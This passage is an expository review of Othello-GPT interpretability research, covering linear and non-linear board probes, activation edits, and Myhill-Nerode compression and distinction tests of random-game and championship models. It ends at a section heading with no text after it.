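# Board representations and inconsistent play in Othello-playing transformers

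## Othello, the move-predicting transformer and two tests for a board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* to study whether a language model trained only to continue sequences learns just surface correlations among the symbols or also builds an internal model of the process that produces them. They could check the answer in Othello, where that process is a board and a short list of rules, neither of which is included in the network's input.

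To test whether Othello-GPT represents the board, several groups have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, that recover the board from the network's internal numbers. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, instead compared the network's output after different move orders that lead to the same board. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT, and the results differ between them. The one trained on random games treats such move orders alike, and the one trained on tournament games mostly does not. The best-known linear-probe results come from the random-game model.

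### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The columns are lettered a to h from left to right, and the rows are numbered 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4. Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour.

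Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must flip every disc that their move encloses, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. A player passes only when they have no legal move. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

In the primer chapter *Rules and notation*, former world champion Brian Rose works through an opening. Black plays f5. The white disc on e5 now lies between black discs on d5 and f5, so it turns black. White answers with f6. The diagonal from d4 to f6 now has white discs at both ends, so e5 turns white again. Black then plays e6, which encloses e5 between black discs on e4 and e6, and e5 changes colour for the third time in three moves.

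Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sort illegal moves into three kinds. After f5 f6 e6, with White to move, e6 is illegal because it is occupied, and a1 is illegal because a disc of either colour there would enclose nothing. The third kind is a move that only the other player could make, such as c4, where a black disc would enclose the white disc on d4. Because legality depends on whose turn it is as well as on the discs, "board state" here means the content of all 64 squares together with the player to move.

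### From a game to a sequence of tokens

Since the four central squares are full from the start, every move goes to one of the other 60. Li and colleagues gave each of these squares a number and treated a game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, usually called tokens. The opening above is three tokens long. The sequence omits colours and flips, which a reader can recover only by replaying the game. It also omits passes, so counting the moves does not always show whose turn it is.

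Their start position is the mirror image of the tournament one, but the game is otherwise the same. They list Black's possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, while the World Othello Federation lists C4, D3, E6 and F5.

### The transformer and its activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following a single token through it. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for the token and adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both parts add their results to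 the vector instead of replacing it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the steps as follows, with $x_t^l$ for the vector at move $t$ as it enters layer $l$, and $h$ running over the layer's attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part:

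$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^l + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_l^h(x_t^l), \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

Attention also uses the vectors of moves before $t$, which the notation doesn't show, but it never uses those of later moves. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into 60 scores, one per square, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

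Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 heads each, vectors of 512 numbers, and about 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The parameters, including the vectors for the 60 squares, start out random, so nothing in the network initially marks f5 and f6 as neighbours. Training compares the predicted probabilities with the move that came next in the record and adjusts the parameters to make that move more probable. After training, the parameters stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular game, mostly the vectors $x_t^l$.

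### Two training sets, two models

Li and colleagues trained the championship model and the random-game model with the same architecture but on different sets of games. For the "championship" set, they combined 7,605 and 132,921 human tournament games from two online sources and used four fifths of them for training. For the "synthetic" set, they generated 20 million training games of legal but otherwise random moves.

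Training on the random games also rewards a model much more directly for identifying legal moves than training on the tournament games does. If every legal move in the random games is equally likely, as Nanda and colleagues describe them, an ideal predictor spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, and it needs only the board state to do so. An ideal predictor of tournament play would put almost no probability on a legal blunder, and it could improve its predictions by using information about which openings players favour.

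Both models mostly propose legal moves. Li and colleagues checked each model's most probable next move at every step of games outside the training set. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the random-game model gives to all illegal moves, and found that it rises as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

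To test whether the random-game model had simply stored its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game starting with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%, which memory for whole sequences cannot explain. They concede in a footnote that the reduced set may still contain some of the boards in the test games, since different move sequences can lead to the same board, though the network's input never contains a board.

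### Probes

Error rates of this kind measure only a model's output. A probe examines the activations. It is a separate classifier, usually a very simple one, trained to predict from them a property that the experimenter already knows, such as the content of a square. To build one for Othello-GPT, a researcher runs the trained model on many games and stores the activation vector at a chosen layer after each move. An ordinary program replays the same games and labels each square correctly, for instance as black, white or empty. The probe trains on these pairs of vectors and labels while the model's parameters stay fixed. Its score is the share of labels it gets right on pairs held back from training.

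A linear probe has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the vector of 512 activations and $W$, for a single square, is a table of 3 × 512 weights. Each of the three possible answers gets a score that is just a weighted sum of the activations. Nanda and colleagues fit such weights for all 64 squares and train a different probe for each layer.

Taken at face value, a high probe score means that the activations encode the board in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The list of moves already determines the board, and no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does, as Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?*, citing earlier work. The model therefore can't add information about the board, but a probe can show that the model has made that information much easier to extract.

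To judge how much easier, we need to compare the result with a probe on an untrained network or with a prediction from the moves alone. Whether a square is occupied is easy to predict from the moves. As Li and colleagues note, it is a linear function of them, because a disc never leaves its square. Colour is harder to predict, as the three flips of e5 suggest.

Garg gives two further reasons for caution. The first is that a powerful enough probe can learn to do the task itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this point to the original probes of Li and colleagues, which were small nonlinear networks and might have computed the board on their own. A linear probe is much less able to do this. The second reason, which applies equally to linear probes, is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers test for this with a procedure called intervention, in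 which they edit the activations and check whether the predicted moves change to fit the edited board.

### Same board, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues' approach requires no access to activations. It relies on the fact that the legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board and whose turn it is. If two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, exactly the same sequences of moves can legally follow.

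The opening f5 f6 e6 has a partner of this kind, e6 f6 f5. The two orders produce different boards after one move and after two, and then meet:

| Moves played | f5 f6 e6 | e6 f6 f5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black: d5, e4, e5, f5. White: d4 | Black: d5, e4, e5, e6. White: d4 |
| 2 | Black: d5, e4, f5. White: d4, e5, f6 | Black: d5, e4, e6. White: d4, e5, f6 |
| 3 | Black: d5, e4, e5, e6, f5. White: d4, f6 | Black: d5, e4, e5, e6, f5. White: d4, f6 |

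Game players call such a pair a transposition. After either order, White has two legal replies: f4, which flips e4 and f5, and d6, which flips d5 and e6. A model that tracks the board should treat both openings alike.

The rules of Othello can be described exactly as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which each symbol read determines the next state. Formally, the automaton is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$. For Othello, $Q$ contains every board state plus one "reject" state, and the alphabet $\Sigma$ contains the 60 squares. The transition function $\delta$ takes a state and a legal move to the next state, carrying out the flips and any forced pass. An illegal move leads to the reject state, which the machine never leaves. The start state $q_0$ is the opening position, and the set $F$ of accepting states contains every state except the reject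 state.

Write $\Sigma^*$ for the set of all finite sequences of moves, the empty one included, and $L$ for the subset that the automaton accepts, which here means the legal ones. Two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are Nerode-equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both:

$$s_1 \sim_L s_2 \iff \text{for all } x \in \Sigma^*:\; (s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L)$$

The openings f5 f6 e6 and e6 f6 f5 are equivalent in this sense, but the two-move sequences that begin them, f5 f6 and e6 f6, are not. Black can play e6 after f5 f6 but not after e6 f6, because e6 is already occupied.

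John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that some finite automaton recognises $L$ if and only if $\sim_L$ sorts all sequences into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton then has exactly one state per class:

$$|Q_{\min}| = |\Sigma^*/{\sim_L}|$$

Therefore, for any two different states $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the smallest automaton, some continuation $x$ distinguishes them, meaning that exactly one of $\hat\delta(q_1,x)$ and $\hat\delta(q_2,x)$ lies in $F$, where $\hat\delta$ applies $\delta$ to the moves of $x$ in order.

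An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so finiteness is not an issue. The theorem is useful here because it characterises states purely by what may follow, without reference to discs or colours, so an experimenter can look for them in a model's output. The classes are slightly coarser than board states. For example, two full boards with different winners are different states of the game, but they fall into one class because no move can follow either. Move sequences that lead to the same board state always allow the same continuations.

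Because a model outputs probabilities, not a list of legal moves, Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.01. Their compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state. A model that accepted every move would pass, so they add a distinction test, which checks whether the accepted continuations differ correctly after sequences that reach different states. They also prove that a model accepts exactly the legal continuations of every legal sequence if and only if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after each one. This result does not cover models that are only nearly perfect at predicting legal next moves.

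A good predictor of human games could fail on the transposition. The sample game in *Rules and notation* begins f5 f6 e6 f4. Reflected across the diagonal from a1 to h8, it begins e6 f6 f5 d6. A network that had learned only such habits, and nothing about the board, might put nearly all its probability on f4 after the first order and on d6 after the second, with the other legal reply below the threshold each time. Every move it proposed would be legal, and a probe might still recover the correct state of all 64 squares from its activations after both orders. Conversely, a model might treat the two openings identically while representing the board in a form that no linear probe can read. These possibilities leave open whether a trained model can pass one test and fail the other, and whether a model that does so has recovered the state of the game.

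## Reading the board from a model trained on random games

The earliest probes of Othello-GPT could read its board well only if they were non-linear. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations after each of the eight layers to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained ones. The best linear probe mislabelled 20.4% of squares for the random-game model and 26.7% for the untrained network, compared with 53% for always answering "empty".

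They then added a hidden layer to the probe:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two tables of weights would be equivalent to a single table, and the probe would be linear. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe mislabelled after each layer.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, random-game | Non-linear, untrained | Non-linear, championship | Non-linear, random-game |
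|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

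The hidden layer barely helps the probe on the untrained network, even though that network's activations also preserve some information about the moves. Training must therefore have made the board easier to extract, and the probe is not simply replaying the game from the move information. Noise does not explain the differences, since no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points over 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

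At its best layer, the random-game model's probe gets about one square in 64 wrong, compared with about six for the championship model's probe.

### Editing the board by gradient descent

To test whether the random-game model uses the board that the probe reads, Li and colleagues changed the model's activations and looked at the moves it predicted. For example, after the opening f5 f6 e6, White has two legal replies, f4 and d6. If the black disc on e5 were white, White would have six: c5, d6, e3, e7, f4 and g5. If the model uses the board, changing only e5 in its activations should make those six moves the most probable, even though four of them are illegal in the game it received as input.

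The edit reverses the usual training of a probe. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the activation vector $x$ changes in small steps until the probe reports the desired board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large when the probe gives $B'$ a low probability, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The edit applies only to the vector at the latest move. After editing one layer, the experimenters let the model compute the next, edit that one too, and continue to the last layer. A single edit is unlikely to work because the later layers also use the vectors of earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers.

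They scored each edit by comparing the model's $N$ most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where $N$ is the number of legal moves. Each illegal move among the model's $N$ and each legal move missing from them counts as an error. The test used 1,000 edited boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that cannot. Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors respectively when scored against the altered boards. With edits from layer 4 onwards, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

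The unreachable boards provide stronger evidence. No training game contains such a board, so the model cannot have memorized which moves tended to follow it. It must be computing the moves at least partly from the edited contents.

In the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda accepted the result as strong evidence but was uneasy about the method's use of gradient descent, a tool so powerful that it can easily push a network far from its normal way of working. If the model really represents the board, a much simpler probe and edit should be enough.

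### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

Nanda came across the simpler description while examining single neurons in the random-game model. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd-numbered moves to a white disc on one square together with a black disc on another, and on even-numbered moves to the same two squares with the colours swapped. One would expect this from a neuron that detects the player's own discs and the opponent's, rather than black and white discs, since the same network predicts the moves of both sides.

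Nanda then trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to move and another only on positions with White to move. Each was close to perfect in the middle of the game. The black-to-move probe also worked fairly well on White's turns with its outputs reversed, and the two probes' learned directions were nearly negatives of each other.

A short calculation shows why this arrangement defeats a linear probe with black/white labels. For an occupied square, let $r = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player to move and $r = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = 1$ if Black is to move and $t = -1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $rt = 1$. If the activations encode $r$ and $t$, the difference between a linear probe's scores for black and for white has the form

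$$ar + bt + c$$

and it must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. There are two ways for a disc to be black, $r = t = 1$ and $r = t = -1$, and adding their conditions gives $2c > 0$. Adding the conditions for the two ways of being white gives $2c < 0$. No choice of weights can satisfy both. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $r$ and $t$, and Nanda suspects that the non-linear probes of Li and colleagues did just that.

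Nanda and colleagues therefore kept the linear probe and changed the labels to mine, theirs and empty. On 1,000 games held back from training, the probe labelled 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.6% after the seventh. A linear probe of the same model with black/white labels never exceeded 75%. Some of the model's attention heads also fit the new labels, since each attends only to moves by the player whose turn it is or only to moves by the opponent, and so switches between odd and even moves as the game goes on.

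The new encoding loses no information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert it back into colours. It is also all the prediction task requires, since a move's legality depends only on which discs are the mover's own.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

A linear probe also supplies a recipe for editing. Its weights contain one vector of 512 numbers for each square and each possible content. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues take the vector $w$ for "mine" on that square, scale it by a factor $\alpha$, and add it to the activations:

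$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

They do this in each layer, using the vector the probe learned for that layer, and let the model finish its computation. Adding the vector for "empty" instead erases the disc. The procedure involves no search, so it is much less likely than gradient descent to find an unrelated change that happens to produce the right moves.

The edit worked just as well as the gradient method. For discs that changed owner, it cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. For erased discs, it cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11. However, the edit needs to cover enough layers. In Nanda's earlier case studies, which changed a single layer, the newly legal moves became much more probable but usually stayed somewhat less probable than the moves that had been legal all along.

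Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the model does not always work out legal moves from a finished board. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the most probable moves were exactly the legal ones. They read off each layer's moves by applying the model's final linear map to that layer's output. If the model always worked from a finished board, the correct board would appear first. From about move 30, this order holds less and less often, and near the end of the game the legal moves often appear before the correct board. The pattern persists when the test requires only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

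Their explanation is that late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, the model can also use simpler rules that don't need the whole board. The model still seems to use the board to some extent, since in 1,000 edits made after move 30, the average error fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

### Other sizes, other rules and other language models

These linear results all come from one set of trained weights. For *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own models on more than 20 million random games. Their eight-layer model gave almost the same probe accuracies as the original, from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the last.

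They also trained models with fewer layers. Even a model with one layer and a single attention head proposed a legal move about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer models, about as well as from the first layer of a deeper model. Editing the activations gave a different result. At a point in a game, Hazineh and colleagues took two alternative next moves, ran the model on the second, and altered the activations at one layer until the probe's output matched the board that the first move would have produced. They then checked whether the model's output resembled its output after the first move.

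In the eight-layer model, this worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its most accurate. It failed in the one-layer models. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer model.

Edits to the last layers may fail because too little computation follows them to work out which moves are legal. Li and colleagues gave the same reason for the weakness of edits confined to the deepest layers. In a one-layer model, the activations after the only layer go straight into the final linear map, so the model can no longer use the board there, even though a probe can read it with about 90% accuracy. The weak results late in the game are harder to interpret, because the edits by Nanda and colleagues did work there. The difference may come from the method, since those edits covered every layer,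 while Hazineh and colleagues changed one layer at a time.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) varied the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the enclosed discs. In another, enclosed discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained eight-layer transformers on either one game or a mixture of two, and linear mine/theirs probes could read the board for every variant. The probes were more accurate in later layers and in models trained on only one game.

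In the mixed models, Chawla and colleagues used the probe for ordinary Othello to edit boards of the other game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for the game with disappearing discs, whose probe directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67 with the ordinary ones (identical directions would score 1). Another variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stood for which square. The two sets of probe directions had a similarity of about 0.03 in this case, but a single rotation of the whole activation space raised it to 0.98. The same procedure applied to random directions gave 0.68. These results make it unlikely that the mine/theirs board is a peculiarity of one training run, or even of the exact rules of Othello.

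In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language-model designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on both original data sets. When the models were trained on all the random games, each one's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When they were trained on all the championship games, the rate was between 3.3% and 13.7%, depending on the design and on whether the model had first been trained on ordinary language.

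Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about the board is much weaker than they take it to be. They looked for a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's for the same games, and reported how similar the two became. They did not train probes on the true content of the squares. The similarities range from 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger support for a learned board than the probes offer. But two models could resemble each other because both had learned the same statistics of move sequences. The models they compared were also trained on only 20,000 games each. With so few, those trained on random games still predicted an illegal move between 24% and 38% of the time, so agreement among them can hardly show that they had all learned the right board.

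### How much of a probe score comes from easy cues

A high score can still mislead if the labels are easy to guess or if the probe learns to compute them itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on the probe called a control task. The experimenter assigns each input word a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have no structure to discover, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised them, and its success on the real labels is then weaker evidence about the model.

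Control tasks do not account for easy cues in the real labels, and in Othello these cues are considerable. The list of moves shows which squares are empty and the colour of every disc that has not been flipped since a player placed it. After f5 f6 e6, someone who ignored every flip would get 63 squares right and only e5 wrong.

The usual baselines do not capture this well. Nanda and colleagues report that a probe of an untrained network scored between 34% and 37%, worse than always answering "empty". Guessing each square's most common content at each point in the game scored 61.8%, but ignores the moves played in the particular game.

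Garg built a stricter one. It uses a description of the game that records, for each square, whether anyone has played there, which player did so and how long ago, but never works out a flip. Several kinds of classifier then learn to predict the square's content from this description. The best of them sets the floor, the accuracy that is available without computing flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The distance between the two is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

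$$U = \frac{A_{\mathrm{probe}} - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}{1 - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the flip-free description, and a score of 1 means it reads the board perfectly.

Garg applied this to the released random-game model on 1,000 new random games. The model's top move was legal in 99.94% of positions, or 98.67% directly after a pass, which the input does not show. The results for the probes were:

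| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% |
| Black/white/empty | Non-linear | 0.80 | 0.892 | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe falls below the floor, so its 74.5% accuracy is not evidence that the model computes flips. The mine/theirs probe is well above the floor. As a further check, Garg gave one linear probe both the flip-free description and the activations. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 with mine/theirs labels but did not raise it with black/white labels.

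The 92% is approximate. A better flip-free description, or one that guessed at flips with rules of thumb, would raise the floor and lower the share. The recovered shares may also be too low, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies. The small sample probably also explains why the non-linear probe did so much worse than that of Li and colleagues. Neither point changes the main result, because 98.6% is far above anything the placement of discs can explain.

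### From single squares to whole boards

An accuracy of 98.6% per square sounds nearly perfect, but a board has 64 squares. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be

$$0.986^{64} \approx 0.41$$

so about 59% of the boards would contain at least one mistake. At the 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues reached with a larger training set for the probe, the same calculation gives 77% perfect boards. For comparison, the championship model's best non-linear probe, with 90.6% of squares correct, would get an entire board right about once in 500 positions.

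The errors are probably not independent, though. One move can flip a whole line of discs, so a computation that misses the move's effect is likely to get several neighbouring squares wrong. An unmarked pass can affect more squares, because if the activations reflect the wrong player to move, "mine" and "theirs" may be reversed all over the board. Errors also cluster towards the end of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops.

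Clustering of this kind leaves more boards perfect. Suppose that accuracy per square was 99.9% in half of all positions and 97.3% in the other half. The average would still be 98.6%, but about 56% of boards would be entirely right, even if errors were independent within each half. Without assuming independence, the share of perfect boards could be anywhere from about 10%, if no board had more than one wrong square, to 98.6%, if all errors fell on the same few boards. Finding the true share requires counting the boards that are entirely right.

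Some of the wrong squares will be the probe's errors, not the model's. A wrong square also doesn't have to produce an illegal move. The model needs to get only one line of enclosed discs right to propose a legal move, so it can choose legally in 99.94% of positions even if many of its boards contain a mistake. Treating two move orders alike is harder, because every legal continuation then matters.

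### What is missing for the championship model

None of the studies cited here reports a linear mine/theirs probe of the championship model. The evidence on its board comes mainly from Li and colleagues' black/white probes. Their linear probes had an error of about 24%, but this is weak evidence, because the same kind of probe also did badly on the random-game model, whose board later turned out to be almost perfectly readable. Their non-linear probes are more informative. The error was 9.4%, far below the 25% for an untrained network, so the championship model encodes a good part of the board, but with several squares wrong in a typical position. Nanda remarks in passing that this model "seems to have a much worse world model".

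Li and colleagues did edit the championship model's activations, though for a different purpose. They changed the content of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. In the random-game model, almost only the squares that made the move legal had an effect. In the championship model, those squares usually mattered too, but so did many others, as expected if the model also learned which moves strong players prefer. These results suggest that the championship model uses its board representation. They don't measure how accurately its predictions match an edited board, and the error counts of 0.12 and 0.06 come from the random-game model.

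It is also unclear why the championship model's board representation is worse. The model learned from human strategy, but it also had only about 112,000 training games instead of 20 million. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the number of games matters a great deal. When they trained their models from scratch on 200,000 random games, the top move was illegal 14% to 21% of the time, and the rate fell below 0.1% only with the full set.

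The missing probe affects how we interpret any inconsistency in the championship model's play. If a mine/theirs probe recovered the model's board with 99% accuracy, but the model still treated equivalent move orders differently, that would show that a readable board does not guarantee consistent predictions. If the accuracy stayed near 90%, the inconsistency might come from errors in the model's representation of the board.

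## Consistency tests on the random-game and championship models

### Exact and nearly exact prediction

The compression and distinction tests compare whole continuations, although Othello-GPT predicts only one move at a time. Vafa and colleagues justify comparing whole continuations with a proposition about exact prediction and an example showing that nearly exact prediction guarantees little.

Let $m(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model gives to move $a$ after the sequence $s$, and let $\epsilon$ be the acceptance threshold. The model accepts a continuation $a_1 a_2 \ldots a_k$ after $s$ if it accepts each of its moves in turn:

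$$m(a_j \mid s\,a_1 \ldots a_{j-1}) > \epsilon \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \ldots, k$$

Let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts after a sequence $s$, and let $L^W(q)$ be the set that the rules allow from state $q$. The model recovers the automaton if $L^m(s) = L^W(q)$ for every legal sequence $s$, where $q$ is the state that $s$ leads to.

By their proposition, recovery is equivalent to accepting exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. Recovery implies this condition because two identical sets of continuations contain the same continuations of length one. Conversely, suppose the model meets this condition. Each move in a legal continuation is legal when played, so the model accepts the whole continuation. An illegal continuation has a first illegal move, which follows a legal sequence, so the model rejects that move and therefore the continuation.

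This seems to justify the usual practice of checking single next moves, but only if the model is exact. A trained model never is, and a high average score is weak evidence that it tells states apart well. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns of $n$ rows until the grid is full, and four in a row has no effect. The state is the number of discs in each column, and any column that isn't full is a legal move.

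Now take a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It ignores its input, so it has no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, and the share of states in which no column is full is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In all these states, every move the model could propose is legal. It scores above 99% on next moves without distinguishing any two boards.

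Different Othello boards can share a huge number of legal continuations. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest continuation that is legal on only one of them is four moves long, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

### The boundary between two boards

The same thing happens in Othello after a single move. White can reply d6, f4 or f6 whether Black opens with f5 or e6, so a test of the next move cannot distinguish the two boards. If White replies f6, Black can then play c4, d3, e6 or f7 in the game that opened with f5, and c4, d3, f5 or g6 in the game that opened with e6. If White replies d6 or f4 instead, Black has the same five legal moves in both games, so the difference appears later.

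Vafa and colleagues use the term Myhill-Nerode boundary for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state and illegal from another:

$$B^W(q_1,q_2) = \{a_1 \ldots a_k \in L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2) : a_1 \ldots a_j \in L^W(q_1) \cap L^W(q_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}$$

The boundary from the board after f5 to the board after e6 has no members of length one, and two members of length two, f6 e6 and f6 f7. The boundary is different in the other direction, from e6 to f5, where the members of length two are f6 f5 and f6 g6.

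A model has a boundary of its own, $B^m(s_1,s_2)$, which the same formula gives with $L^m(s_1)$ and $L^m(s_2)$ in place of the legal sets. Let $D^W$ be the set of all continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and let $D^m$ be the set of those that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Two scores compare the boundaries, here shortened to $B^W$ and $B^m$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap D^m|}{|B^W|}$$

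$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap D^W|}{|B^m|}$$

Boundary recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$. Boundary precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that truly distinguish the two states. The model that plays every Connect-4 column with equal probability has a recall of 0 for every pair of different boards, because it never rejects a continuation.

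A model can also lose points without accepting an illegal move. Suppose a model accepts only f6 as a reply to f5 or e6, then only e6 and c4 after f5 f6, and only f5 and d3 after e6 f6. Its boundary from f5 to e6, counting continuations of up to two moves, consists of f6 e6 and f6 c4. But c4 is legal in both games, so f6 c4 does not belong in the boundary and the precision is 1/2. The model also misses f6 f7, so its recall is 1/2.

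Vafa and colleagues report average precision and recall for the distinction test. In the compression test, both sequences lead to the same state, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after $s_1$ that it rejects after $s_2$.

### The scores of the two models

A full boundary has far too many continuations to compute, so Vafa and colleagues sample them. For the compression test, they simulate 1,000 random games, collect the boards that at least two of the games visit, and pick one at random, along with two different move sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to it. They then draw 30 continuations to the end of the game from the model's predictions after $s_1$, using only moves with a probability above 0.01, and check whether every move in these continuations also has a probability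 above 0.01 when the game starts with $s_2$. If a single move fails, the pair scores 0. A larger sample could only reveal more failures, so the reported score is an upper bound.

For the distinction test, they choose two different boards at the same move number in the simulated games. They estimate the model's boundary from 30 continuations drawn from the model, and the true boundary from 30 random legal ones. They ran each test 1,000 times on the two models that Li and colleagues had released, with these results:

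| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random-game model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True rules of Othello | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the championship model fails the consistency test. The random-game model, from which a linear probe can read the board almost perfectly, comes close to the maximum on all three scores. The best-known Othello probe results therefore do not contradict the failed test, because the two come from different models.

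In the MIT news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa attributes the difference to variety in the training data. Random players make every kind of legal move, including bad ones that champions would avoid. This explanation is plausible, but there were also many more random games than championship games, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

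The championship model scores zero on the compression test, the same as an untrained network. The significance of this apparently serious failure depends on which boards the test uses, how strict the scoring is and what a threshold of 0.01 means for a model of expert play.

### Shared boards come from the opening

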